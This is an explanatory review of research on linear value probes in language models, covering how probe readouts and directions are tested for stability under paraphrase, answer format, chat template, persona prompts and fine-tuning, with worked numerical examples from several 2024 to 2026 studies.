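# Testing whether value probes in language models survive changes of wording, answer format and chat template

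## What a value probe is and what invariance would mean

Researchers usually probe a large language model's values by giving it questions, often from surveys written for people, and scoring its replies. Small changes of wording can change the scores a lot. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 2.125 points further to the economic right in Spanish than in English on the official wording of an ideological questionnaire, but the difference was −0.031 on a paraphrase. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that it is hard to conclude anything about a model's values from answers that change while the meaning of the question stays the same.

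Some researchers therefore look for a more stable signal inside the model. A value probe is a small model, usually linear, trained on a language model's internal activations to predict what the language model prefers or endorses. Researchers hope that the language model represents a preference before it produces an answer, in a form that paraphrasing doesn't change, and that wording mostly affects how the preference is turned into an answer. This may not be true, and there may be no stable preference to find. The language model computes its activations from the same words it responds to, so a probe's predictions could be as sensitive to phrasing as the answers are.

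### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In most current models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so a token's vector after layer 20 is its starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 vectors, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which to read.

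How well a probe predicts a model's preferences depends on which layer and tokens it reads. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes at 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to predict which tasks the model would choose to do. The correlation between the probes' predictions and the model's preferences was about 0.6 at layer 2, rose to about 0.83 around layer 30, and then fell slowly. Probes trained on any of the tokens at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's reply did about equally well, while those trained on an average over the words of the task did visibly worse.

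Boundary tokens are an attractive place to apply a probe because the model has processed the whole request by that point. But they also come after the full question and any instructions about how to answer, and some of them belong to the chat template, the fixed markup around each turn. Changes to the wording, answer format or template, which are what a test of invariance would vary, can therefore all affect what the probe reads there.

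### Two ways to build a probe

The more common method is regression. For each of many items (statements, tasks, outcomes) the researcher records an activation vector x and a number for how much the model favours the item. Regression then finds a list of weights w and an offset b so that

readout = w·x + b

comes as close as possible to those numbers. The dot product w·x multiplies each coordinate of x by its weight and adds up the results. The weight vector w is the probe direction, and the readout changes only when x moves along it; movement at right angles to w has no effect. For yes-or-no labels, logistic regression does the same job. With thousands of weights and only some thousands of items a regression can fit its training data almost perfectly and still be useless, so researchers penalise large weights and score the probe on items it has not seen. Gilg and colleagues fitted theirs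 on 4,000 tasks. On unseen tasks its readout correlated with Gemma's preferences at 0.867, and at 0.834 when the unseen tasks came from a topic missing from the training data.

The other method needs no fitting. It takes the average activation for items the model favours and subtracts the average for items it rejects. The result, called the difference of means, points from "rejected" to "favoured". This method ignores how widely the activations vary within each group, so the two methods can give different directions. For example, if activations have only two coordinates, the difference of means might be (1, 1). If the variance within each group is 4 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, a probe built to separate the groups gives the first coordinate less weight and points along (0.25, 1).

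Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use one formula, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, for both the difference of means and the version that corrects for scatter within the groups. Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the scatter within the groups, I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable number. A large λ gives the plain difference of means, and a small one gives the corrected version. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a paper on probes for true and false statements, argued for the plain difference because logistic regression can produce a direction that deviates from the feature of interest to cancel out another feature that overlaps with it.

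The standard measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. In the toy example it is 0.86. For real models, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports similarities between the two methods of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, but only 0.80 for honesty in the Qwen model, where the two groups overlapped more. So two teams can get different probe directions from the same model and the same wording if they use different methods.

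For yes-or-no labels, the usual score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random positive case a higher readout than a random negative one. If two favoured items have readouts of 3 and 1 and two rejected items have readouts of 2 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The score depends only on the order of the readouts, so adding 100 to all of them does not change it.

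Steering uses the same direction to try to change the model's behaviour, by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model is running. When Gilg and colleagues pushed one task's tokens along their direction and the rival task's tokens against it, the chance that Gemma picked the boosted task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99 across the range of steering strengths they display. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences even better, but steering hardly changed the model's choices. Sadeghi and Becker, who worked on truthfulness and sentiment, found that the best direction for steering is generally not the best one for probing. Even when steering changes behaviour, it does not show that the probe's readout is stable.

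### Where the labels come from

A probe learns whatever its labels record, and one source of labels is the model's own answers to value questions. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and had it either support or oppose each one, or rate it from 0 to 9. After balancing the statements between support and opposition, they took the direction along which the activations varied most, rather than fitting a regression. At layer 28, this direction correlated at 0.892 with the model's final choice. If the model's answers depend on the wording, a probe trained or checked against them may pick up the same dependence, which is a weakness when testing for invariance.

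Pairwise choices spread the risk over many comparisons. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model sees two outcomes, labelled A and B, and has to name the one it would prefer, with each pair shown in both orders. A statistical model then assigns every outcome a utility with mean μ and variance σ², chosen so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

matches the observed choices, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in mean utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84% of the time. Linear probes can predict these utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models. Gilg and colleagues took over the method for choices between tasks.

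The third source is text annotated for the values in it. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) merged three such datasets and trained a probe with ten readouts, one for each value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used scheme (security, power, self-direction and so on). It reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Labels that come from outside the model need not concern its own preferences. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a linear probe to pick the reply that people had preferred, and it succeeded on about 61% of unseen pairs. This shows that the model's activations carry information about human preference, but the model itself might well favour the other reply.

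### Recognising a value and favouring it

A probe may detect that a text is about honesty, or it may track whether the model favours honesty in a particular case. Papers use the term "value probe" for both.

The probes in *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) clearly detect whether a passage concerns a value, not whether the model favours it. GPT-4o wrote short texts about ten values, including curiosity and discipline, and scored each token from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. A high readout from the curiosity probe means that the passage concerns curiosity. Passages that praise curiosity and passages that sneer at it are both relevant, so the labels don't train the probe to distinguish them. Liscio and colleagues' probe comes closer to measuring what the model favours, because they apply it to conversations in which the model itself argues for a position. But they also tell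 the model which side to argue, and a model told to argue for security will express security whatever it would otherwise choose.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) labels the presence of a value in a text separately from the text's stance on it. An AI judge first marks which values are present, then scores the stance on each as +1 for endorsement, −1 for discouragement or 0 for neutral discussion. A probe trained on the presence labels learns to recognise when a value is present. The stance labels are the right kind for a value probe, but they still describe the text's stance rather than the model's.

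To show that a probe tracks how much a model favours an item, a researcher can keep the item fixed and change what the model likes. Gilg and colleagues placed a ten-sentence biography before the tasks and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. Both versions mention the same subject, so a probe that detects only topic should give nearly the same readout for both. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, their probe's readout changed more for the task matching the subject than for any of the 49 other tasks.

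Even then, the readout may be broader than a value. The axis that Lu and colleagues derived from value statements had a correlation of 0.995 with one derived from statements about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b". It seems to track agreement in general. Such a readout could be very stable under rewording, but this would show that the model's agreement with a sentence is stable, rather than its values.

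### Three things that could stay the same

Invariance means that a result stays the same, within a margin set beforehand, under changes that preserve meaning. For a value probe, the result could be at least three things: the readout for a single item, the ranking of a set of items, or the probe direction itself. One of these can stay the same while another changes.

Suppose a probe gives readouts of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 for three statements, in favour of candour, loyalty and thrift, and the margin for change is 0.2. After a rewording, the readouts are 1.2, 0.2 and −1.3. Each has dropped by 0.8, well outside the margin, but the ranking is the same. The rewording doesn't affect comparisons between the model's values, but it causes a false alarm for loyalty if the alarm is set to go off below 0.5.

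Two values also sometimes swap ranks while both readouts stay within the margin, as when candour and loyalty start at 1.0 and 0.9 and end at 0.9 and 1.0.

Probes with different directions can give the same readouts. Suppose the three statements have the activations (2, 2), (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), so that the second coordinate duplicates the first. A probe with w = (1, 0) and a probe with w = (0, 1) give identical readouts for all three, although their cosine similarity is 0. Real activations have thousands of coordinates and much of this duplication. This is one reason Gilg and colleagues could train separate probes for seven personas (characters the model plays on instruction), find an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 between them, and still find that each probe predicted the other personas' preferences to some extent.

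Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured the same gap with probes for harmful requests, changing the model rather than the wording. Further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the original probe, applied unchanged, moved by between −0.011 and +0.027. Geometry explains part of this. If both groups are round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by 30 degrees keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. The probes mostly did better than that. The geometric argument doesn't depend on what the probe measures, so a rotated direction should be weak evidence against a value probe too.

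A cosine between two directions is meaningful only if both are in the same units. Tsatsos got cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model family when a few very large coordinates were left unscaled. Cosines can also fall without any rewording. Gilg and colleagues refitted their probe after dropping one source of tasks at a time, and the new directions had cosines of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original. A cosine of 0.8 after a paraphrase could therefore be only noise of this kind.

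A probe's direction w can also stay the same while its readout changes. If a rewording leads the model to choose loyalty over candour, the activations of the two statements may swap positions along w. A newly trained probe would then find the same w and correctly reverse the ranking. Researchers therefore need the model's choices under both wordings to tell whether a changed readout is a probe error.

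### One question in six versions

The table carries a single value question through the changes that matter here.

| Version | What the model receives | What the readout should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "A doctor should tell a patient a painful truth even if the patient has not asked. How far do you agree, from 1 to 5?" | Sets the baseline |
| Paraphrase | "Doctors ought to share bad news with patients who have not asked for it. Rate your agreement from 1 to 5." | Stay within the margin |
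| A/B choice | "Which is better? A: the doctor tells the painful truth unasked. B: the doctor waits to be asked. Reply A or B." | Stay within the margin |
| Free answer | "Should a doctor tell a patient a painful truth unasked? Answer in a few sentences." | Stay within the margin |
| Different chat template | The original words, with other markup around the user's turn | Stay within the margin |
| Reversed meaning | "A doctor should keep a painful truth from a patient who has not asked. How far do you agree, from 1 to 5?" | Change, in step with the model's preference |

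The last row tests sensitivity, which requires the readout to change when the meaning or the preference does. Invariance alone is not enough, because a probe whose weights are all zero gives the same readout for everything and passes the first five rows perfectly. Suppose the first five versions give readouts of 1.4, 1.3, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.3. If the reversed version gives −1.1, the probe is behaving like a measure of what the model favours, but if it gives 1.3, the probe is probably detecting talk of doctors and painful truths.

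A value probe's readout should probably reverse when a statement is replaced by its opposite, but not always. The model might be indifferent, in which case both readouts should be near the middle. It might also agree with both the statement and its opposite, as people sometimes do on questionnaires, and then a readout that stays high accurately reflects the model's inconsistency. Reversing the statement is most informative for items on which the model's own answers also reverse.

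The A/B row changes more than the answer format, because the prompt now also contains the opposing option. A readout taken at the end may therefore reflect the pair of options, or the letter the model is about to produce. Gilg and colleagues avoid this problem in training by using A/B choices only to obtain the labels and reading the activations from a prompt that contains a single task. The template row has a different problem, since a new template can remove the token at which the probe was reading.

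### Frozen and refit probes

If the probe works on the original question but fails on the A/B version, the model's activations may no longer encode its preference, or they may encode it along a different direction. Two tests can distinguish these cases.

In the frozen test, the researcher applies the original w and b to the new version. This shows whether the existing probe still works after the change, which matters to anyone who wants to run it on prompts they cannot foresee. In the refit test, the researcher trains a new probe on the new version, again scores it on unseen items, and checks whether it does as well as the old one. This shows whether a linear probe can still read out the preference.

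When a frozen probe, one that is not retrained, fails on new inputs, that alone reveals little about what the model represents. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from outside the study of values. The probe had to identify which of nine numbered sentences the researchers had disturbed inside networks with random, untrained weights. Frozen and applied to new numbered sentences, it was right 20.6 to 28.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the numbering from the same sentences, its accuracy fell to between 11.1 and 12.2%, close to the 11.1% expected from guessing. Removing the numbering also shortened the text and shifted every position, and Rubin and colleagues caution that such a failure does not establish that the information is gone. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*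 (2025), some probes transferred from one model to another did badly on code and on identifying languages, but retraining them on the new model fixed the problem.

Comparing the frozen probe with the refitted one also measures its loss more fairly. In Tsatsos's Llama family, the harmful-request probe scored 0.908 on its original model and 0.897 when applied frozen to the successor, a drop of 0.011. A probe refitted on the successor scored 0.930, so the frozen probe fell short of it by 0.033, three times as large as the drop between models.

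One can also keep w and refit only the offset b, a simpler fix that falls between the two tests. That would be enough for the three statements whose readouts all fell by 0.8.

When refitting a probe, the researcher must also choose whether to label the data with the preferences the model showed under the original wording or those it shows under the new one. These labels differ if, for example, the model agreed that the doctor should speak up but picks the opposing option, B, when given the choice. If a probe trained on the old labels succeeds, that would mean the original preference can still be decoded even though the answer changed, which is what people hope to get from a value probe. A probe trained on the new labels could succeed even if the preference changed every time the question did.

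## Evidence from answers to reworded value questions

Researchers know much more about how wording changes a model's answers than about how it changes a probe's readout. The answers still matter for probes because they show how much variation a probe would have to be robust to, and because many probes are trained with the answers as labels.

### How far harmless changes move an answer

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, "probing" means asking value questions rather than reading activations. The researchers put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the questions' presentation in ways that should not change what a model values. They used three prompts: a plain one, one that began the model's reply ("Certainly! I would select option"), and one that first gave a worked example about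 which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the options and replaced their letters with other labels, such as digits.

Each answer was scored in three ways. Token likelihood uses the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. Sequence perplexity scores the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", by how predictable its tokens are on average. Text generation samples ten replies and counts the options chosen. All three gave unstable results, though larger models were steadier. Token likelihood is the closest of the three to a value probe, because each letter's score is a weighted sum of final-layer activations, with weights from the model's own output layer. It was not consistently steadier than text generation when the prompt changed, and on the Llama and Qwen models it was less steady when the options changed. So computing a score directly from activations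 doesn't in itself remove the effect of wording.

Sequence perplexity did best, but part of its advantage may come from how it is calculated. Once a model has produced "A", the words "Strongly agree" are almost certain to follow, and averaging over these predictable tokens flattens the distribution. If the letters A and B have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and each answer has three more tokens that are nearly certain, the method gives about 0.63 and 0.37. Flatter distributions tend to differ less from one another. This would fit the results, in which perplexity had the smallest shifts in distribution for every model but its top answer changed less often for only some of them.

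Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared such shifts with differences between people in different countries. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 opinion questions with four-point scales. They reversed the scale, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. With answers scored from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A shift of 0.114 is equivalent to about a third of the answers moving one step in the same direction.

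Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.770 for long-term versus short-term orientation but only 0.015 for attitudes to power. Not all of these results are clear evidence of instability, because some of the larger effects, such as 0.298 for avoiding uncertainty, were not statistically significant. Khan and colleagues also count a change of role, from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach, as trivial, but people in those roles could reasonably want different letters.

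### Long answers, abstentions and actions

People mostly use language models for replies longer than a letter or a number. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values behind short choices with those in long answers, using 1,360 everyday dilemmas and a list of 301 values. In the short version, the model chose between two actions, each linked to a set of values. The researchers estimated how strongly the model favoured each value by treating each set as a team and running TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the most important, and GPT-4o tagged the values in each. In a ten-argument answer, a value scored −0.2 if it first appeared in the second argument and −0.9 if it first appeared in the ninth.

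The two sets of scores correlated only weakly in all five model families. Long answers of different lengths also agreed poorly, although answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with answers with 5. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions and human preferences helped a little. But the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the long version works only if a model can sort its arguments by importance when told to. OLMo was inconsistent even across repeated samples of the same long answer. The two scoring methods also differ so much that they might give somewhat different scores even to a model with perfectly stable values.

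The option to abstain can matter even more than length. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, based on its choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. It chose the midpoint for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again ranked some countries above others.

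I don't think we can conclude that forcing a choice created the ranking. If GPT-4o had no leaning, its forced choices should be random or depend on the position of the options, and asking about each pair in both orders should mostly cancel this out. The neutral answers could also be a habit from training, since "all lives are equal" is the expected thing to say. Forced choice does hide how strong a leaning is, however. In *Utility Engineering*, an outcome that a model picks 98% of the time gets a utility about two standard deviations above that of the alternative, whether the preference is strong or very weak.

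In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and the models did so between 48% and 100% of the time. When the researchers dropped these answers and ranked the values by the rest, the new rankings agreed better with the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, partly because few decisive choices remained to rank. So a model may have a few firm preferences among many weak ones, and a forced-choice ranking mixes the two.

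If the answers reflect something the model values, they should predict its judgments elsewhere. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* tests this with everyday scenarios written by GPT-4-turbo. In one, a character's spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the model rates two responses: preparing a room, or looking for an assisted living facility nearby. Most correlations between these ratings and the model's answers to the matching survey questions were only 0.1 to 0.3. This is weak support for the survey answers, but the model was only rating descriptions of actions, and those ratings may have been unreliable too.

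### Why the studies disagree

Earlier results were more encouraging. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) concluded in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* that large models were about as consistent as people. They tested models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o on 8,000 questions about more than 300 topics, comparing answers across paraphrases, translations, related questions, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Their inconsistency measure is 0 when the answers are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options. On related questions, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and human participants 0.29.

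Model size explains some of the disagreement. That conclusion applied to models with at least 34 billion parameters, but all of Nair and Wang's were much smaller. Newer large models also answer paraphrased questions consistently. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading model families each gave the same verdict on both versions of a reworded scenario in at least nine of ten pairs, though ten pairs is a small sample. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had Llama-3.3-70B compare countries on traits such as which has "better vibes". Paraphrasing significantly changed the choices in 3 of 30 tests, where chance would produce one or two. But Khan and colleagues found large format effects in some of the biggest models then available.

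Consistency also depends on the topic, though not always in the same way. Moore and colleagues found less consistency on controversial topics like euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones, and Nair and Wang found less on public issues than on everyday dilemmas. But *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) found that models were no less consistent on medical dilemmas that divided physicians. The study asked 12 models about 50 dilemmas, ten times each, and 11 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. However, it repeated each question in the same words, and a model that gives the same answer every time can still change it when the question is reworded.

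Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure consistency. Suppose one model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.52 to 0.48, and another's falls from 0.95 to 0.75. Only the first model's top answer changes, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the distance between distributions, is about fifty times larger for the second. This might explain why Moore and colleagues, who used a measure of this kind, found base models (those without fine-tuning for chat) more consistent than fine-tuned ones. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* reports that the answer distributions of most base models shifted less, but their top answers changed more often.

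Answers to two wordings can also correlate highly even when the total score changes. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports item-level correlations of 0.79 to 0.97 between answers to the official and paraphrased questionnaires, but the paraphrase removed GPT-3.5's gap between Spanish and English. If a rewording shifts many answers slightly in the same direction, the correlation hardly changes, but the shifts add up in the total score.

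Researchers disagree about whether forced choice makes models' values look stronger or weaker. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' choices became close to random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, and another in which cultural leanings grew stronger when the models could answer freely.

### Three explanations for the same answers

A model might agree that a doctor should tell a patient a painful truth, but pick "wait to be asked" when the question is changed to a choice between A and B. This has at least three possible explanations, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which is correct.

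The model may have a stable preference for telling the truth that its output doesn't reliably express, for example because it tends to pick the second option. A value probe would be most useful in this case. Some evidence suggests that measurement at the output can fail in this way. Some models put much of their probability on a version of the answer letter that begins with a space, which is a different token from the letter alone. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* reports that counting one version instead of the other could change more than half of the answers. The prompt and the activations were the same, so the model's preferences can't have changed. But this only shows that the scoring was unreliable, not that the model had a stable preference.

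The model may instead have no settled preference, so that the wording determines the answer. The high rates of "equal" and "depends" fit this explanation, although they would also fit a model that has preferences but has learned to sound neutral. If there is no preference, a probe can't recover one, but it might still give a stable readout of something else, such as the topic.

The third possibility is that the model has real preferences that depend on the context. Trhlik and colleagues asked models to make the same comparisons while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. On Llama-3.3-70B, switching between these contexts significantly changed the choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrases. The changes were also systematic, with all five models tested leaning further towards countries in the Global South when writing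 a video script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least, so more capable models were not steadier.

If preferences depend on context, a good probe's readout should change when the context changes, but not when a question is reworded within the same context. But a model writing a Reddit post may only be predicting what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

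More than one of these explanations can be true, even for the same question. Unstable answers are neither evidence of an underlying stable preference nor proof that there is none.

### What this means for probe labels

A probe trained on a model's answers depends on how the researchers obtained them. GPT-4o's comparisons of lives in different countries are an extreme case. With the five-point scale, every country gets a label of 0.50, so a probe has nothing to learn. With the four-point scale, which has one fewer answer option, the same model ranks the countries.

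*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.73 between value profiles from ratings and those from choices, but 0.43 between profiles from ratings and those from free answers. A probe trained on one kind of answer could therefore score poorly when tested against another, even if it had learned its own labels perfectly. Random errors in the labels limit its measured accuracy further.

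Averaging over formats helps with some of these problems but hides others. *Utility Engineering* combines the answers from both orders of a pair, so a habit of choosing "A" doesn't favour either outcome. But a model that always chooses "A" then scores 50%, just like one that is indifferent. The largest models in that study had very coherent preferences, with fewer than 1% of sampled triples forming a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x). This is evidence that the labels are not just noise, but only for the format used to collect them.

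Rankings seem to be safer probe labels than exact utilities. Across Trhlik and colleagues' contexts, the rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96, but the ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically varied by a factor of about 2.5 from one context to another. A probe trained to predict exact utilities would learn values specific to one context, even if the order of the outcomes carried over to the others.

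## Tests that carry a value probe to new tasks, prompts and personas

Gilg and colleagues trained the most thoroughly tested value probe so far on exact utilities, though these may not be the safest labels. They tested the probe on topics missing from its training data, on prompts that change what the model likes, and on characters that the model plays.

### From choices to a readout

The pool held 6,000 tasks, including real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose which one to complete. These choices are a little closer to real behaviour than those in *Utility Engineering*, where a model only names the state of the world it would prefer.

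Six thousand tasks make about 18 million pairs, which is too many to ask a model about. *Utility Engineering* therefore uses early answers to choose later questions. The researchers start with random pairs, arranged so that every item appears equally often, and fit a first set of utilities. They then pick new pairs whose utilities are close and whose items have had few comparisons, refit the utilities, and repeat. They favor close pairs because a choice between tasks with very different utilities adds little information. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project as Gilg's paper, about 15 comparisons per task were enough for the utilities from separate runs to correlate at 0.94.

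For the activations, Gilg and colleagues used prompts with a single task. On Gemma-3-27B they read the vector x at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, and on Qwen-3.5-122B at the last token before the reply. They then fitted the probe by ridge regression, which looks for the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ (μᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here μᵢ is the utility of task i, and α sets the size of the penalty on large weights. They set aside 1,000 tasks for choosing α, but the choice made little difference. The correlation stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 at three values of α from 1,000 to about 21,500. They tested the probe on another 1,000 tasks, using utilities from a separate round of choices.

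### Topics and the text-encoder baseline

The readout could reflect only a task's topic. Gemma tends to choose mathematics tasks and avoid harmful requests, so a probe that detected only these two kinds of task would predict many of its choices.

Gilg and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into 14 topics, training the probe on 13 and predicting utilities in the one left out. The correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.834 on Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 on Qwen. Variance explained fell from 75% to 70% on Gemma and from 89% to 76% on Qwen. Qwen's probe seems to have relied more on topic, though it was still more accurate than Gemma's on unfamiliar topics.

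They also trained a probe on the activations of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder, which turns a passage into a vector summarising its content. The encoder has no part in Gemma's choices, so whatever its probe can predict about them must come from the text of the task. This probe did worse than the probes on both models, and the gap widened on topics left out of training.

How much this shows depends on the encoder. The earlier report used one with only 22 million parameters, whose predictions on unfamiliar topics correlated with Gemma's utilities at 0.35, against 0.82 for the probe on Gemma itself. A commenter objected that such a small encoder was not a fair comparison. With the 8-billion-parameter encoder, the baseline came close to the correlation of 0.63 for the base version of Gemma, which had no chat training. The remaining gap might arise only because chat training teaches a model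 to gather information about the task at the boundary between turns, where the probe reads it. The report's author accepted that comparing base and chat models can't rule this out. The commenter suggested training probes on one model's activations to predict another model's preferences. If each model's activations predicted its own choices better than the other model's activations did, this would be better evidence that each model has special access to its own preferences.

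### Changing what the model likes

Like the biography test described earlier, several other experiments kept the task and changed the preference. The simplest put a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" before the task. On tasks about the subject mentioned, the change in the probe's readout correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. In a harder version, the task involved two conflicting preferences, as when a model told to love mathematics and hate cheese got a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.86 to 0.88. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh the two preferences, so the probe must be picking up something about how the model resolves the conflict.

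In the most striking test, Gilg and colleagues prompted the model to be Damien Kross, an evil persona who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote a reply fulfilling each request into the conversation as if the model had produced it. With no persona prompt, when Gemma acts as its usual helpful self ("the Assistant"), the average readout at the end of the reply was 4.52 lower for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it was 1.15 higher. The text encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't change sign, which suggests that nasty words in the prompt don't fully explain the reversal.

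But the reversal happened only on Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and everywhere on Qwen, the difference shrank but kept its sign. The encoder probe also swapped its scores for true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie, so the content of the prompt alone can produce some reversals of this kind.

### Predicting another persona's choices

Gilg and colleagues then measured the utilities of six personas separately and tested whether a probe trained only on the Assistant could predict them. The evil persona's utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences would score about −0.15 or a little closer to zero. The Assistant probe scored +0.243 on the evil persona's activations.

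This is good evidence that the probe is not a copy of the Assistant's preferences, but its predictions are weak. A correlation of 0.243 explains 6% of the variance. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the probe would put two tasks in the right order 58% of the time, compared with 45% for the Assistant's own utilities.

The result also seems fragile. In the earlier report, a probe trained on the default persona predicted the preferences of the same character, Damien Kross, at −0.16. That probe had more training tasks and read the token that opens the model's turn, not the one that closes the user's. It isn't clear which difference, if any, reversed the sign. A probe trained on another villain predicted Kross's preferences at 0.68, so the activations contained the information, but the default persona's probe direction didn't capture it.

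Seven personas, including the Assistant, give 42 pairs in which a probe is trained on one persona and tested on another. In every pair, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44. The probe trained on a contrarian persona transferred best, although it was the least accurate on its own persona. The probe trained on a slacker persona was the most accurate on its own persona but transferred worst. A probe's accuracy under the original conditions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will survive a change.

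Training a probe on several personas helps it carry over to new ones. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on an unseen persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. Training on several phrasings of each item might similarly help a probe carry over to new wording.

Probes transferred much worse when the persona came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist that picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The Assistant probe's predictions correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist probe's predictions correlated with the Assistant's utilities at +0.05, although each probe predicted its own persona well (0.94 and 0.71). Transfer was better on Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe trained on the standard chat model beat the baseline on all 11 fine-tuned characters. However, that result uses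 the best of five layers for each character, which inflates the probe's performance. The two results may differ because the sadist's training changed the model more than the Llama characters' training did, or because a smaller model has less capacity to represent its personas' preferences separately.

### Steering, and other directions that work

Steering gives some evidence that Gemma uses the probe direction when it chooses. The large effect described earlier came from steering at layer 23, although the probe predicts best at layer 32. Steering worked between layers 17 and 26, and a random direction of the same strength had no effect. The Assistant's direction also shifted the choices of the six other personas, moving the chance of picking the boosted task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. It could make the evil persona choose the harmless task, which is hard to explain if the direction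 only represents obedience to the persona prompt.

The earlier report found an effect of only about 17 percentage points, using a probe from layer 31. That layer was probably too late in the model, although the report also used a different set of task pairs. The later figures may be slightly inflated, since the researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results.

On Qwen, steering at the best of six layers moved choices by 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, and making the steering up to 40 times stronger didn't restore the effect. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and other research has found that adding a single direction works less well on such models. The failure leaves Qwen's probe without causal support, but it doesn't show that the probe is wrong.

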